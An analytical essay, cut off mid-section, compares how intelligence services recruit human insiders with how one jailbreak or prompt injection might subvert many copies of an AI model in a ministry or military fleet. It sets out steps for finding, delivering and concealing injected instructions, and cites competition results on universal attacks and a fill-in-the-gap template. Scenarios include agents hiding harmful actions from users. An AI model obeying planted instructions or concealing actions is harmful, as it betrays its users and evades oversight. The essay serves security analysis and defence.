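# Recruiting human spies one at a time and subverting many copies of an AI model with one attack

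## Recruited spies, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Foreign intelligence services often recruit someone who already has access to a ministry's files and collect whatever that person can pass on. Governments have begun to give AI models access to the same kinds of files, and an attacker who gets the right text into a model's input can turn the model against the organisation that runs it. The comparison matters mostly because a ministry's officials are all different people, while its AI systems may be many copies of one model.

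Suppose an intelligence service wants 50 insiders in a foreign ministry. If people do the ministry's work, the service has to choose 50 officials, and a case officer (who recruits and handles spies) has to cultivate each one separately before making an approach that may well fail. An offer that tempts an official with debts won't tempt a colleague who has money and a grievance. Now suppose 50 copies of one AI model do the same work. The service looks for text that makes the model act against the ministry, and can then try the same text on all 50 copies. The service would have to test how many copies the text subverts, and it would need more than a working text to succeed.

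The US government defines the insider threat by access and harm, regardless of motive. The official wording, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), covers harm that an insider may do through authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", so a careless official counts as well as a traitor. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, instead define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they add that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". For comparing people with software, it is more useful to define an insider slightly more widely, as any person or AI system whose authorised access someone could use against the organisation that granted it. Every official in the ministry is then an insider, and so is every copy of the model. A recruited spy is a human insider who works for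 a foreign service, and Martin and Mercer think insiders recruited and directed by a hostile state can do the most harm.

Intelligence officers call such a spy an agent, but an AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser, that carries out a task in several steps for a user. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a similar working definition. A copy is one running instance of a model. A fleet is all the copies of one model that an organisation runs, so a ministry that buys models from two suppliers has two fleets.

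Text can subvert a copy of a model in two main ways. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads while working, such as an email, that turns the model against its user. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Both arrive as text, so the model may act on a sentence in a stranger's email as if its user had written it.

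### What copies share and where they differ

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that training has fixed. To run it, a computer uses those numbers and the incoming text to calculate a probability for each possible next word. All the copies in a fleet have the same weights, so exactly the same text produces the same probabilities in each, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If some string of words makes one copy likely to obey a stranger, it makes every copy that receives the same input equally likely to do so, whereas no two officials are alike in this way.

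"The same input" is a hard condition to meet, though, because a copy's input includes its standing instructions, the documents it has open and the conversation so far. A copy that sorts visa applications has different instructions from one that summarises cables, so the same attack text leads to different probabilities for the next word in each. Chance also matters, because the software usually draws each next word at random according to those probabilities. The same text can therefore fail on a copy in the morning and succeed on it in the afternoon. If a text works one time in five and only this random draw decides the outcome, ten tries on one copy will succeed at least once about 89% of the time, but each try gives somebody another chance to notice.

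Copies can also differ in things outside the model, such as their tools and permissions, which determine how much harm a successful attack can do. Developers and customers also add filters, which are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and try to block attacks. If the ministry uses a different filter for each department, a text that gets past one filter may be blocked by the next. A single filter used everywhere would be a second weakness that all the copies share, in addition to their weights.

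Suppose each of 50 officials has a 10% chance of agreeing to spy, independently of the others. The service can expect five recruits, is almost certain (99.5%) to get at least one, and has practically no chance of getting 25. Now suppose 50 copies of a model do the same jobs, and the service has a 10% chance of finding an attack that works on every copy. The expected number is still five, but the service has a 90% chance of getting none and a 10% chance of getting all 50. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail together from one cause. With these odds, recruiting people is the better way to get a single source, while attacking the copies is the better way to control an entire department. Real fleets fall somewhere between the two patterns, because instructions, filters and chance all make copies less alike.

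### Why prompt injection is the closer parallel to recruitment

The Forum uses "prompt injection" for both direct injection, in which a user types in text to override a system's instructions, and indirect injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, document or tool output that the system later retrieves. Direct injection largely overlaps with jailbreaking. For espionage, it is better to treat the two kinds separately, because an indirect attacker reaches the system through material it retrieves rather than by typing into it.

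Someone who jailbreaks a model is its user. He has an account, and he wants the copy working for him to do something its developer forbids. A foreign intelligence service has no account on the ministry's system. To get one, it would have to steal a login or recruit an official, and recruiting an official is what it hoped to avoid by attacking the model.

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection from outside the organisation. In the Forum's example, an unknown sender's email contains hidden instructions that direct the recipient's AI agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. The recipient has done nothing wrong and still trusts the agent, which keeps its access but now follows an outsider's instructions. Recruitment involves three corresponding parties: an employer, a trusted employee and a foreign service that turns the employee against the employer. Martin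 and Mercer note that most known human insiders turn after they have joined, and that deliberate infiltrators are less common. An injection likewise acts on a system already in service. The counterpart of an infiltrator would be a model that somebody had corrupted before the ministry acquired it, a possibility Martin and Mercer also raise.

Jailbreaking is still part of the attack. A service can open an ordinary account with the company that supplies the ministry and study the commercial version of the model at leisure. If the hidden instructions require something the model normally refuses to do, the text has to overcome that refusal as well as redirect the work.

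The parallel is weak on consent. A recruited spy has usually made a decision and will go on acting on it, whereas an injected copy has agreed to nothing. The nearest human equivalent may be an official who obeys a forged order. The service saves the money and the years of reassurance that a spy can require, but the effect of an injection normally ends with the copy's session, unless the text is stored where later sessions read it. The Forum calls this memory poisoning and warns that an AI agent can keep acting on a corrupt entry in its memory long after the original source has gone.

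### Four steps in turning a fleet

To turn 50 copies, a service has to find an attack, deliver it to each copy, get the copy to do something useful and stay undetected. It has to find the attack only once, however many copies the ministry runs, but it has to repeat the other three steps for every copy, or at least for every group of copies that share a mailbox, a document library or a set of permissions.

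Finding an attack means searching for text that makes the model follow a stranger's instructions. If the ministry's model is also sold to the public, the service can do much of this searching without anyone in the ministry seeing the failed attempts, though the developer may notice odd traffic. An official who turns down an approach, by contrast, can report it the same day. However, the service develops its attack against one version of one model. When the developer retrains the model or the ministry changes supplier, the service has to search again or hope for transfer, which means that the attack also works on a model it wasn't developed against.

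Delivery means getting the text into something a particular copy will read. An email is enough to reach a copy that handles incoming mail. A copy that reads only cables from the ministry's own embassies is much harder to reach, and one on a network with no link to the internet may be impossible to reach without a human accomplice. Shared sources make delivery easier, because one altered page in a common library can reach every copy that looks it up.

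A copy that follows the planted instructions must still be able to do something the service wants. The Forum points out that the same injection may achieve little against an AI agent with narrow permissions, but may lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent has wide access to files and stored passwords. Some practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The theft in the email example fails if any of these is missing. A copy that cannot send email could still do other kinds of harm, such as leaving a paragraph out of a minister's briefing.

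To stay undetected, an attack has to get past the filters, the logs and the people who check the output, on each copy and for as long as the intelligence service wants results. Reusing one text makes this harder, because once a security officer has found it in one mailbox, a search of the logs may turn up every other copy of the model that received it. Fifty recruited officials share no such text, though they may have the same case officer.

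### How far the US military has deployed AI models

No ministry is yet staffed only by 50 copies of an AI model, but the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, has moved quickly in that direction. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that roughly 80,000 of the department's people used generative AI before its recent push. According to a Department of War release dated 31 August 2026, over 1.7 million of its more than three million personnel had used GenAI.mil. The same official estimated in September that about half a million used generative AI almost every day.

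The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a larger number on 23 September, saying that up to two million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used a service, so either use jumped in September or the officials were counting different things. The 1.7 million figure is safer because it is a count of unique users and comes from an official release.

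Many of these people have also built AI agents. In spring 2026 the department added Agent Designer, which lets staff who cannot program build their own agents on Google's Gemini model. Staff built more than 103,000 in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Later counts differ. The CDAO (2026), the department's AI office, wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in June, but at the end of that month Stanley spoke of more than 100,000, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

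Sessions are a better unit than agents for comparison with spies. An agent on GenAI.mil is a saved design that many people can use, while a session is one user's use of one agent, so a session is closer to a running copy. Breaking Defense reported about 180,000 sessions a week in April. Much of what the agents do is ordinary staff work, such as drafting reports on lessons learned, and a human user should review each draft before submitting it.

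These agents are authorised at Impact Level 5, the department's grade for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. When the Department of War launched the platform, it advertised that Gemini could check its answers against Google Search, so text from the open web could reach the agents. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* says that agents can take in various data sources and that their makers can share them with whole teams. The CDAO announced that the department is also moving a library of more than 50,000 policy documents onto GenAI.mil. An outsider would first have to get a text into that library, but a great many copies of the model could then read it.

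AI models are due to spread to classified networks next, and some are already there. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 2026) names eight companies that will supply models at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers information up to secret, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains. The agreements don't show that these models are in use yet, but the military must have had some models doing classified work by September, because Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported a plan to move all such work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' within weeks. A change like that would also force a foreign intelligence service to look for a new attack, unless its old one worked on the new models. Harper's official said that the most advanced models would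 spread to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, which have even tighter controls.

Since 31 August, GenAI.mil has offered OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model alongside Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon says it added them to avoid depending on one supplier. The change also means that an attack on Gemini's weights no longer affects every model copy on the platform.

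Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, comes closest to the imagined ministry. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that the command was creating an "agent workforce" to work beside its human one, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command started in April with a handful of roles and has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team of AI agents. For now a human stays involved in all of the work, Eubank said, and headquarters decides from week to week what the agents may do on their own.

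## Case records of how foreign services recruit insiders

To recruit a spy inside a foreign ministry, a case officer normally works through what the CIA calls the recruitment cycle. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article by Burkett in a CIA journal, lists six steps: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and then either passing the spy to another officer or ending the relationship. The officer repeats the process with each new candidate, and little of what he learned about the last one helps him.

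### Six steps for each spy

Spotting means finding people who can get the information that analysts or policymakers want. Earlier work helps more with spotting than with any other stage of the recruitment cycle, because one staff list covers a whole ministry and a spy already inside can point out colleagues. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, told its officers to look for their first recruits among people who were already informants.

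An officer assessing a candidate checks whether she has the access her job title suggests, and starts to work out what might persuade her to spy and whether she would be good at it. The OSS wanted to know a candidate's interests, weaknesses, character, religion and politics before anyone approached him, and warned that one bad recruit could endanger a whole organisation. What an officer learns about one candidate does not apply to her colleagues.

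Developing means building a relationship. The officer might help with a visa or give advice on a minor problem, so that the other person feels obliged to him and they have a reason to meet again. Later he asks for something small that isn't public. Burkett's example is an internal telephone directory. Someone who has handed one over will find it easier to justify handing over something more secret. The directory may help the officer spot other candidates, but he has to build a new relationship with each of them.

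In the recruiting step, the officer asks the person to spy. The OSS told its officers to fit the appeal to the person, sound him out with half-suggestions and leave themselves a way out if he refused. A successful approach does little to make the next one easier, but a failed one can make it harder, because if the official reports it, the ministry's security staff may warn everyone else.

Handling continues for as long as the spy keeps working. The officer trains him, meets him in secret, sets him tasks and questions him about the results. Burkett says that for every hour on the street, the officer spends many more writing up the last meeting and preparing for the next. The spy also has to do his ordinary job well enough to keep his access. Some spies burn out or decide they can't go on, and others make so many mistakes that the officer has to break off contact for the safety of both. When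 the officer moves to another post, his successor has to take over a relationship that rested on personal trust.

The officer keeps his training, his cover and his knowledge of the city, so a second recruitment in the same ministry should take less work. An attacker who can reuse one text on every copy of an AI model with the same instructions and tools avoids much more work.

### Motives for spying, and why blackmail works badly

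According to Burkett, the average case officer explains why people spy in four words: money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the CIA in Vienna in the 1950s to support both a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of conviction. Compromise means coercion, usually by blackmail. Ego includes resentment, such as that of a military officer who missed a promotion because he wouldn't play office politics.

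Coercion produces poor spies. Burkett says that coerced people are often angry and resentful, and do only enough to avoid punishment. The FBI can offer a suspect a choice between cooperation and jail, but a case officer abroad has no courts to back up such a threat. He may be breaking local law just by meeting the spy, and a coerced spy has a motive and plenty of chances to betray or even attack him. CIA training therefore discourages coercion.

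Burkett also objects more broadly that MICE encourages officers to look for people's weaknesses and try to control them through those weaknesses. He would prefer officers to use six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, known as RASCLS. People tend to return favours (reciprocation), defer to those who seem important (authority) and want things that may soon be unavailable (scarcity). They also tend to act consistently with what they have already done (commitment), warm to people who resemble them (liking) and copy what others do (social proof).

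If these principles worked on everyone, people would be more like copies of a model than they seem. Cialdini describes some human responses as nearly automatic. He tells of a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, chocolate bars at a dollar each. Cialdini bought two, although he doesn't like chocolate. In his experiments, people were also more likely to agree to a modest request if they had first heard a more demanding one.

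Unlike spying, buying chocolate carries no risk of prison, and Burkett gives no figures for how often the six principles have led to a recruitment. He applies them in hindsight to famous spies, and his explanations depend on details of their lives. Popov, he argues, trusted his case officer, George Kisevalter, partly because Kisevalter reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. That resemblance would not have helped with any other Soviet officer. The principles may make a case officer more persuasive on average, but he still has to find out which of them matters to the person he is trying to recruit.

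### The record of 209 American cases

Burkett wrote about how the CIA recruits foreigners, but some of the best public statistics are about Americans who spied on the United States. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 of them for a Defense Department research centre. The centre's staff had built a database from press reports, biographies and other open sources, with some checks against classified files. It covers people convicted of espionage or related crimes, and others who faced clear evidence but defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors. Herbig divided the 209 into three groups by when they began spying.

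| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteers | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| Recruits of a foreign service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
| Recruits of family or friends | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Passed nothing before interception | 6 (9%) | 29 (39%) | 19 (28%) |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 (37%) | 19 (26%) | 12 (18%) |
| Received no payment, where known | 19 of 54 (35%) | 41 of 68 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

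Across all three groups, foreign services recruited 57 people, or fewer than one known American a year for all the world's services combined. Another 120 people volunteered. In the latest group, which covers the years since 1990, 59% volunteered, and foreign services recruited only 16 of the 27 who did not. The authorities stopped 28% of everyone in the latest group before they had passed anything, and only 18% spied for five years or more.

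The table includes only known cases. Herbig says there are undoubtedly others, some secret and some undiscovered, and those spies may well differ from the ones in the table. The FBI watches the entrances of embassies that a volunteer is likely to visit, but it has less chance of noticing someone whom a foreign service has approached quietly. Recruits are therefore probably a larger share of all spies than of the known ones.

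The fall in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage, is also partly an effect of when the data end. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the table leaves out anyone who began in 2005 and was never caught.

The mix of crimes has also changed. Classic espionage, which means passing defence secrets to a foreign government, accounts for 94% of the first group but 78% of the last, because prosecutors have increasingly treated leaks, illegal exports and similar offences as espionage. In seven cases since 1990 the information went to the American public, usually through journalists, so some of the recent volunteers never offered anything to a foreign service.

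The cases mostly support Burkett on motives. Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 37% of those who began later, when loyalty to another country or cause had become almost as common. Coercion was the main motive for five people, all of whom began before 1980. The coders had to infer motives from written sources, and arrested spies tend to describe their motives favorably. That gives them a reason to exaggerate coercion, so five is, if anything, probably too high.

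### What spies cost

Payments to spies are the only part of the cost with much public information. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was trying to avoid bankruptcy, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell information for $50,000. By his arrest in 1994 he had made an estimated $2.7 million, or about $300,000 a year. Herbig counts only three other people who made a million dollars or more. Among people who have started since 1990, nobody made that much, and 12 are known to have made at least $10,000.

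Most of the spies Herbig studied whose payments are known got nothing, but this doesn't show that people will usually spy for free, because the authorities intercepted 46 of the 94 unpaid spies before they could pass on any information and collect payment. Another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and didn't seek payment. Montes lived on her American salary, and Kim Philby, who rose high in British intelligence, spied for the Soviet Union for decades without pay.

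Money can also expose a spy. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but paid more than half a million dollars in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work, and this spending helped expose him. Money is an unreliable means of control, too. Burkett cites Christopher Felix, a former operations officer who often saw American case officers cut off a spy's funds to enforce discipline and warned that this can produce highly unreliable information.

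It is much harder to find out what a service spends on its own officers, their cover and failed approaches. A spy's pay is a poor guide to this spending, because even an unpaid spy may take up years of an officer's time. In *A New Clandestine Service*, written a few years after the attacks of September 2001, the former CIA case officer Gerecht doubts that money is the main constraint. He had never met a colleague who gave up an important operation for lack of funds.

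Gerecht thought the difficulty was meeting the right people. Most CIA officers abroad posed as diplomats, and in countries with a competent security service, such as Egypt or Jordan, the authorities would notice almost at once if a diplomat began to mix with Islamist militants. The CIA's station chiefs discouraged such attempts because they didn't want the host government to expel them. More money would not have solved either problem, so the dollar cost per spy leaves out much of what makes recruitment slow.

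A service that recruits spies one at a time can still lose the cover of many officers through a single failure. In February 2025 the CIA, under an order to help shrink the federal workforce, sent the government's personnel office an unclassified email with the first name and last initial of every employee it had hired in the previous two years. Former officials called it a disaster that might have exposed dozens of young officers, according to a May 2025 Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes. One of them said that many of the new employees' assignments were on hold as a result.

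### Volunteers, friends and relatives

Spies often approach a service themselves, although the example of the ministry assumes that the service has to find each one. Former officers of the CIA's Soviet division told Gerecht that every important Soviet source of the Cold War was a walk-in, meaning someone who volunteered to spy for the Americans. Burton Gerber, who once ran the division, admitted that the few Soviets the CIA did recruit had never been valuable.

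Gerecht was arguing for a radical reform of the CIA and relied on what colleagues told him. His account is still a useful check on Herbig's, because he asked people who had run spies, whereas she counted caught spies. Both found that volunteers matter more than one would expect from the recruitment cycle. Ames also volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union.

A volunteer saves the service most of the work of spotting and developing a recruit, but it still has to make sure that he isn't a double agent and then keep him. Ames had planned to make a single sale, and a less skilful officer might have paid him the $50,000 and never seen him again. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, told Ames that the Soviets cared above all about his safety, and asked how they could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames took out a notepad and wrote down almost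 every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union.

A service can't choose who volunteers. If it wants the official who handles a particular embassy's cables, that person may never come forward. But it can advertise for volunteers. In May 2025 the CIA released two videos in Mandarin that played on discontent in China and explained how to contact the agency anonymously. CIA officials told the Post, without giving numbers, that similar videos for Russians, first released in 2023, had brought in contacts. Such a video is a little like one attack text sent to a whole fleet of model copies, because the agency makes it once and anyone may see it. However, the people who respond were probably already dissatisfied, whereas an injection can succeed without the model having any grievance.

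A more basic objection to the example is that a service may not want 50 insiders. The list that Ames wrote in one meeting was worth more than most networks. Susan Miller, who ran five CIA stations, told the Post she would rather have one good source than 20 mediocre ones, partly because the mediocre ones could go to prison for something inconsequential. Another former official said the best person to recruit in a Chinese embassy is the code clerk, not the ambassador. Subverting many copies of an AI model at once is most useful when the information is scattered among them, or when the attacker wants to disrupt the work. It adds less if one copy can already read everything.

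Recruitment can also spread from one person to the next. Relatives or friends brought in 30 of the 87 recruits in Herbig's study, including 11 of the 27 since 1990. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who spied for about 20 years, ran a spy ring. Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans businessman with an office in Beijing, had a Chinese handler who encouraged him to get information from friends in government jobs. A friend already has the trust that a case officer would have to build, so the service gets its second or third spy with much less work. But Kuo could only draw on people he knew, and when the authorities catch one member of a ring, they have good reason to look at his friends.

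### Cameras, expulsions and hired saboteurs

Recruiting foreigners in person has become harder. A former official told the Post that the number of people the CIA recruits had dropped by "double-digit percentages" since 2019. The exact figures are secret, and part of the drop must be due to the pandemic, when officers could hardly meet anyone. But current and former officials also blamed cameras, phone tracking and biometric border checks, and the Post reported that running a network of spies now takes more money and staff. A senior official said, however, that human intelligence on China, the CIA's main target, had greatly improved.

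*The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, explains how cameras and phones have made it harder for a case officer to reach a meeting undetected. He used to take a long, roundabout route to make sure nobody was following him. In a city full of cameras, the whole route is on film, so nobody needs to follow him. Leaving his phone at home doesn't help, because a phone that suddenly goes silent is also suspicious.

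Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA officer, told the Post that a security service could also use AI to search old footage and discover a meeting months later. Each meeting with a spy therefore adds a lasting risk. Foreign services face the same problem when they work in the West, and a recently retired CIA officer said that Chinese and Russian officers keep getting caught.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in his 2026 annual speech that Western governments had expelled about 1,000 Russian embassy officials since the invasion of Ukraine, and that Moscow now had to rely on local volunteers and criminal go-betweens, according to Știrile ProTV's *Șeful MI5 avertizează că amenințările la adresa Marii Britanii au crescut*. The Slovenian outlet 24ur's report on the speech, *Rusija ostaja največja grožnja, nevarnost terorizma narašča*, describes such operations as relatively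 cheap. But McCallum said that the abilities of these hired criminals still limit how complex an attack in Britain can be, according to Darik News' *Кен Маккалъм*.

In October 2025 McCallum reported a 35% rise in the number of people MI5 was investigating over threats from foreign states (Reuters, 2025). A year later he said that this caseload had quadrupled in a decade, and that investigations linked to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in 12 months (The Jewish Chronicle, *Iranian 'aggression' in UK targets Jews, says MI5 boss*, 2026).

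These figures cover arson and intimidation as well as espionage, so they shouldn't be read as a boom in recruited insiders. Someone who sets fire to an ambulance for money needs no access to secrets. The hired saboteurs show that a foreign state can find people to do a single job without years of cultivation, but not that it can find a cheap replacement for an official in the right department.

### Job adverts and AI personas

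Making first contact with people who have or once had access now takes much less effort. In November 2025 MI5 warned British lawmakers that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn for "outreach at scale" on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, according to AP's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025). NDTV quoted the alert as describing the methods of "a specific group of highly active officers", so a fairly small team may have been behind many approaches.

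*US, 'Five Eyes' Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FBI, MI5 and their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued what they called an unprecedented joint notice about Chinese military intelligence. They said its officers were using a growing range of networking sites and job platforms to approach anyone with access to classified or privileged information.

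A week later the US Justice Department seized 13 websites of sham consulting firms. Their operators had been advertising vague, well-paid consulting jobs since November 2023. They used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, paid for research reports, and pressed the writers for "insider" information. The operators deny that any foreign government was involved, and China denies the accusations of spying.

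A front company of this kind takes little effort to set up. One firm's supposed staff were named after characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*, according to *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. After US authorities seized the websites of a Russian influence operation in 2024, its operators rebuilt them within 24 hours, according to the same brief. Max Lesser, who co-wrote the brief, has since found more than 100 other suspicious domains, and some of the sites kept running after they were exposed, according to LB.ua's *CNN* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a CNN investigation.

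Job adverts help foreign services find potential recruits because people with the right background put themselves forward. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, posted fake job adverts in 2018, before today's AI models existed. Newsbomb's *Κινέζοι κατάσκοποι «ψάρευαν» πληροφορίες από πρώην αξιωματούχους των ΗΠΑ μέσω αγγελιών* cites the Justice Department as saying that 90% of the CVs he received came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes how the mass federal layoffs of 2025 gave such recruiters many more job-seekers to target.

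AI might also reduce the work of developing candidates. SCSP expects AI systems to keep up friendly conversations with many candidates at once for months, remembering every detail, until a human officer takes over. It gives the number as dozens in some passages and hundreds in others. This forecast draws on workshops and research, and no one has measured how many such conversations end in a recruitment. The known uses are more modest. The law firm Steptoe reports that an FBI official, Roman Rozhavsky, has described AI-generated personas and fraudulent firms whose messages often contain no language mistakes.

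SCSP itself doubts that software can take over the whole cycle. It argues that persuading people to betray their country takes a trust that no algorithm can build, and that a spy who learned he had risked his life for a machine might stop cooperating. The first claim looks too confident, given how attached some people already become to chatbots. The second is more persuasive, because a spy in danger needs somebody who can get him out. If SCSP is right about the early steps, a service could have hundreds of promising candidates but only enough officers to handle a few.

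There is much less evidence that contacting people cheaply through such adverts produces insiders with valuable access. Many of the people who answer have already left government. They may remember secrets, but they no longer have authorised access, so they don't count as insiders in a comparison with a ministry's AI systems. According to LB.ua, one of them, the former Pentagon employee Wes Bryant, wrote a report for a supposed Malaysian think tank using only open sources and received $1,200.

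FDD mentions a better-placed target. A supposed business consultant offered a staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000 for information about the committee's work. Two cases are too few to establish a going rate, but information from a current insider probably costs more than an essay by a former one.

Some of the approaches have worked to a degree. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that, according to the prosecutors, the sham consulting firms persuaded US officials to sell sensitive information. The joint notice of June 2026 mentioned people who had faced prosecution or had lost their jobs or security clearances, according to Outlook India. US officials have long warned that such offers can lead to serious espionage. The American Bazaar cites their usual example, former CIA officer Kevin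 Mallory, who received a 20-year sentence in 2019.

It is still unclear how much the recent campaign obtained. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't identify any secret that was passed on, and Newsbomb reported in November that the FBI had yet to determine the damage. But China may not need an especially valuable source. LB.ua points out that dozens or hundreds of harmless-looking reports by different specialists could together give a picture of American security policy. That would be useful to an intelligence service, though quite different from having 50 people inside a ministry who will copy whatever the service asks for.

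Approaching many people with the same story also makes the story easier to expose. Bryant's former colleagues told him that the think tank did not exist and that its representative had been in touch with other Pentagon staff. Andrés Loretdemola, a consultant offered up to $1,000 for reports on Russia and geopolitics, recorded a video call with his recruiter and gave it to the FBI. A former senior State Department official who was asked for a paid assessment of US policy on Venezuela told journalists about the request to warn others. The journalists had already written about the company behind it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026). A reused cover story links its recipients, much as a reused attack text links the copies of a model that read it.

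Rozhavsky also described foreigners who get access directly by taking remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. They do not have to persuade an employee, but they still have to win each job separately and do it well enough to keep it.

Older methods are also still in use. In June 2025 the FBI arrested two people in Oregon and Texas whom the Justice Department accused of working for the Ministry of State Security. The department said their activities included arranging a dead drop, in which one person leaves cash at a hidden spot for another to collect, and helping with efforts to recruit members of the US military.

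## Experiments on whether one attack works on every copy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report on one of the company's leading models, warns that "the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it". That is true only of an attack that works every time, and most don't. A foreign intelligence service would want to know how often a text that has compromised one copy will also compromise the next.

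Researchers call an attack universal if it works on many tasks with little change, and they also study whether attacks transfer to other models. To subvert the ministry's 50 copies of one model, the same text has to work repeatedly on the same weights in different settings, which is a separate question. An attack could work on 20 different tasks but only one time in five on each. It could also transfer to ten other models and still fail on half the copies of the original. Few experiments have tested one text across many copies, so most of the evidence comes from studies that test attacks across tasks or across different models.

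A success rate alone doesn't show whether one attack works on every copy. Suppose 10% of all attempts on a model succeed. One text in ten might work every time, in which case an intelligence service could search for such a text and subvert every copy that reads it in the same setting. Or every text might work one time in ten, in which case sending a text to 50 copies would subvert about five and leave about 45 failed attempts for somebody to notice.

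### One attack on many tasks

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public prompt injection competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

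Across 41 scenarios, participants wrote text to go in a fixed place, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page, which an AI agent would read while doing a job for its user. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. In one, the text had to make an agent checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

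Every model was vulnerable to some of the attacks. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but on Opus in only 13. They could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider attacking a ministry would not have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

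The researchers then searched the successful attacks for nearly identical texts. The largest group had 63 texts, which differed by little more than a sentence or a few words. Between them, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63, telling the agent in each that it was inside a simulation. The next most widely effective group worked in eight scenarios and on five models.

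This is good evidence that one idea can work on very different jobs, but it gives no failure rate because the group contains only attacks that worked. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, so 63 successes leave at least two-thirds of them without a recorded success. The participant may never have tried some of those combinations.

An earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, comes closer to measuring what would happen to copies with different jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, with more than 62,000 successes. Participants could attack a model directly as its user or through planted text. Planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. These rates aren't comparable with the 2026 ones, because the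 later competition also required concealment.

One attack from 2025 used a template with a gap for the harmful request. Sent in a single message, it worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on two models from other companies, Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. If a ministry's 50 copies had differed as much as those scenarios did, the template would have subverted between 16 and 29 of them, depending on the model. All five models are old, and the attacker would still have had to fill the gap with a request that suited each copy's job.

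### The same attack on the same model

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, including on the models where they had first worked. Many failed the second time, though the scenario was the same. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same share as on Gemini 2.5 Pro and some other weak models.

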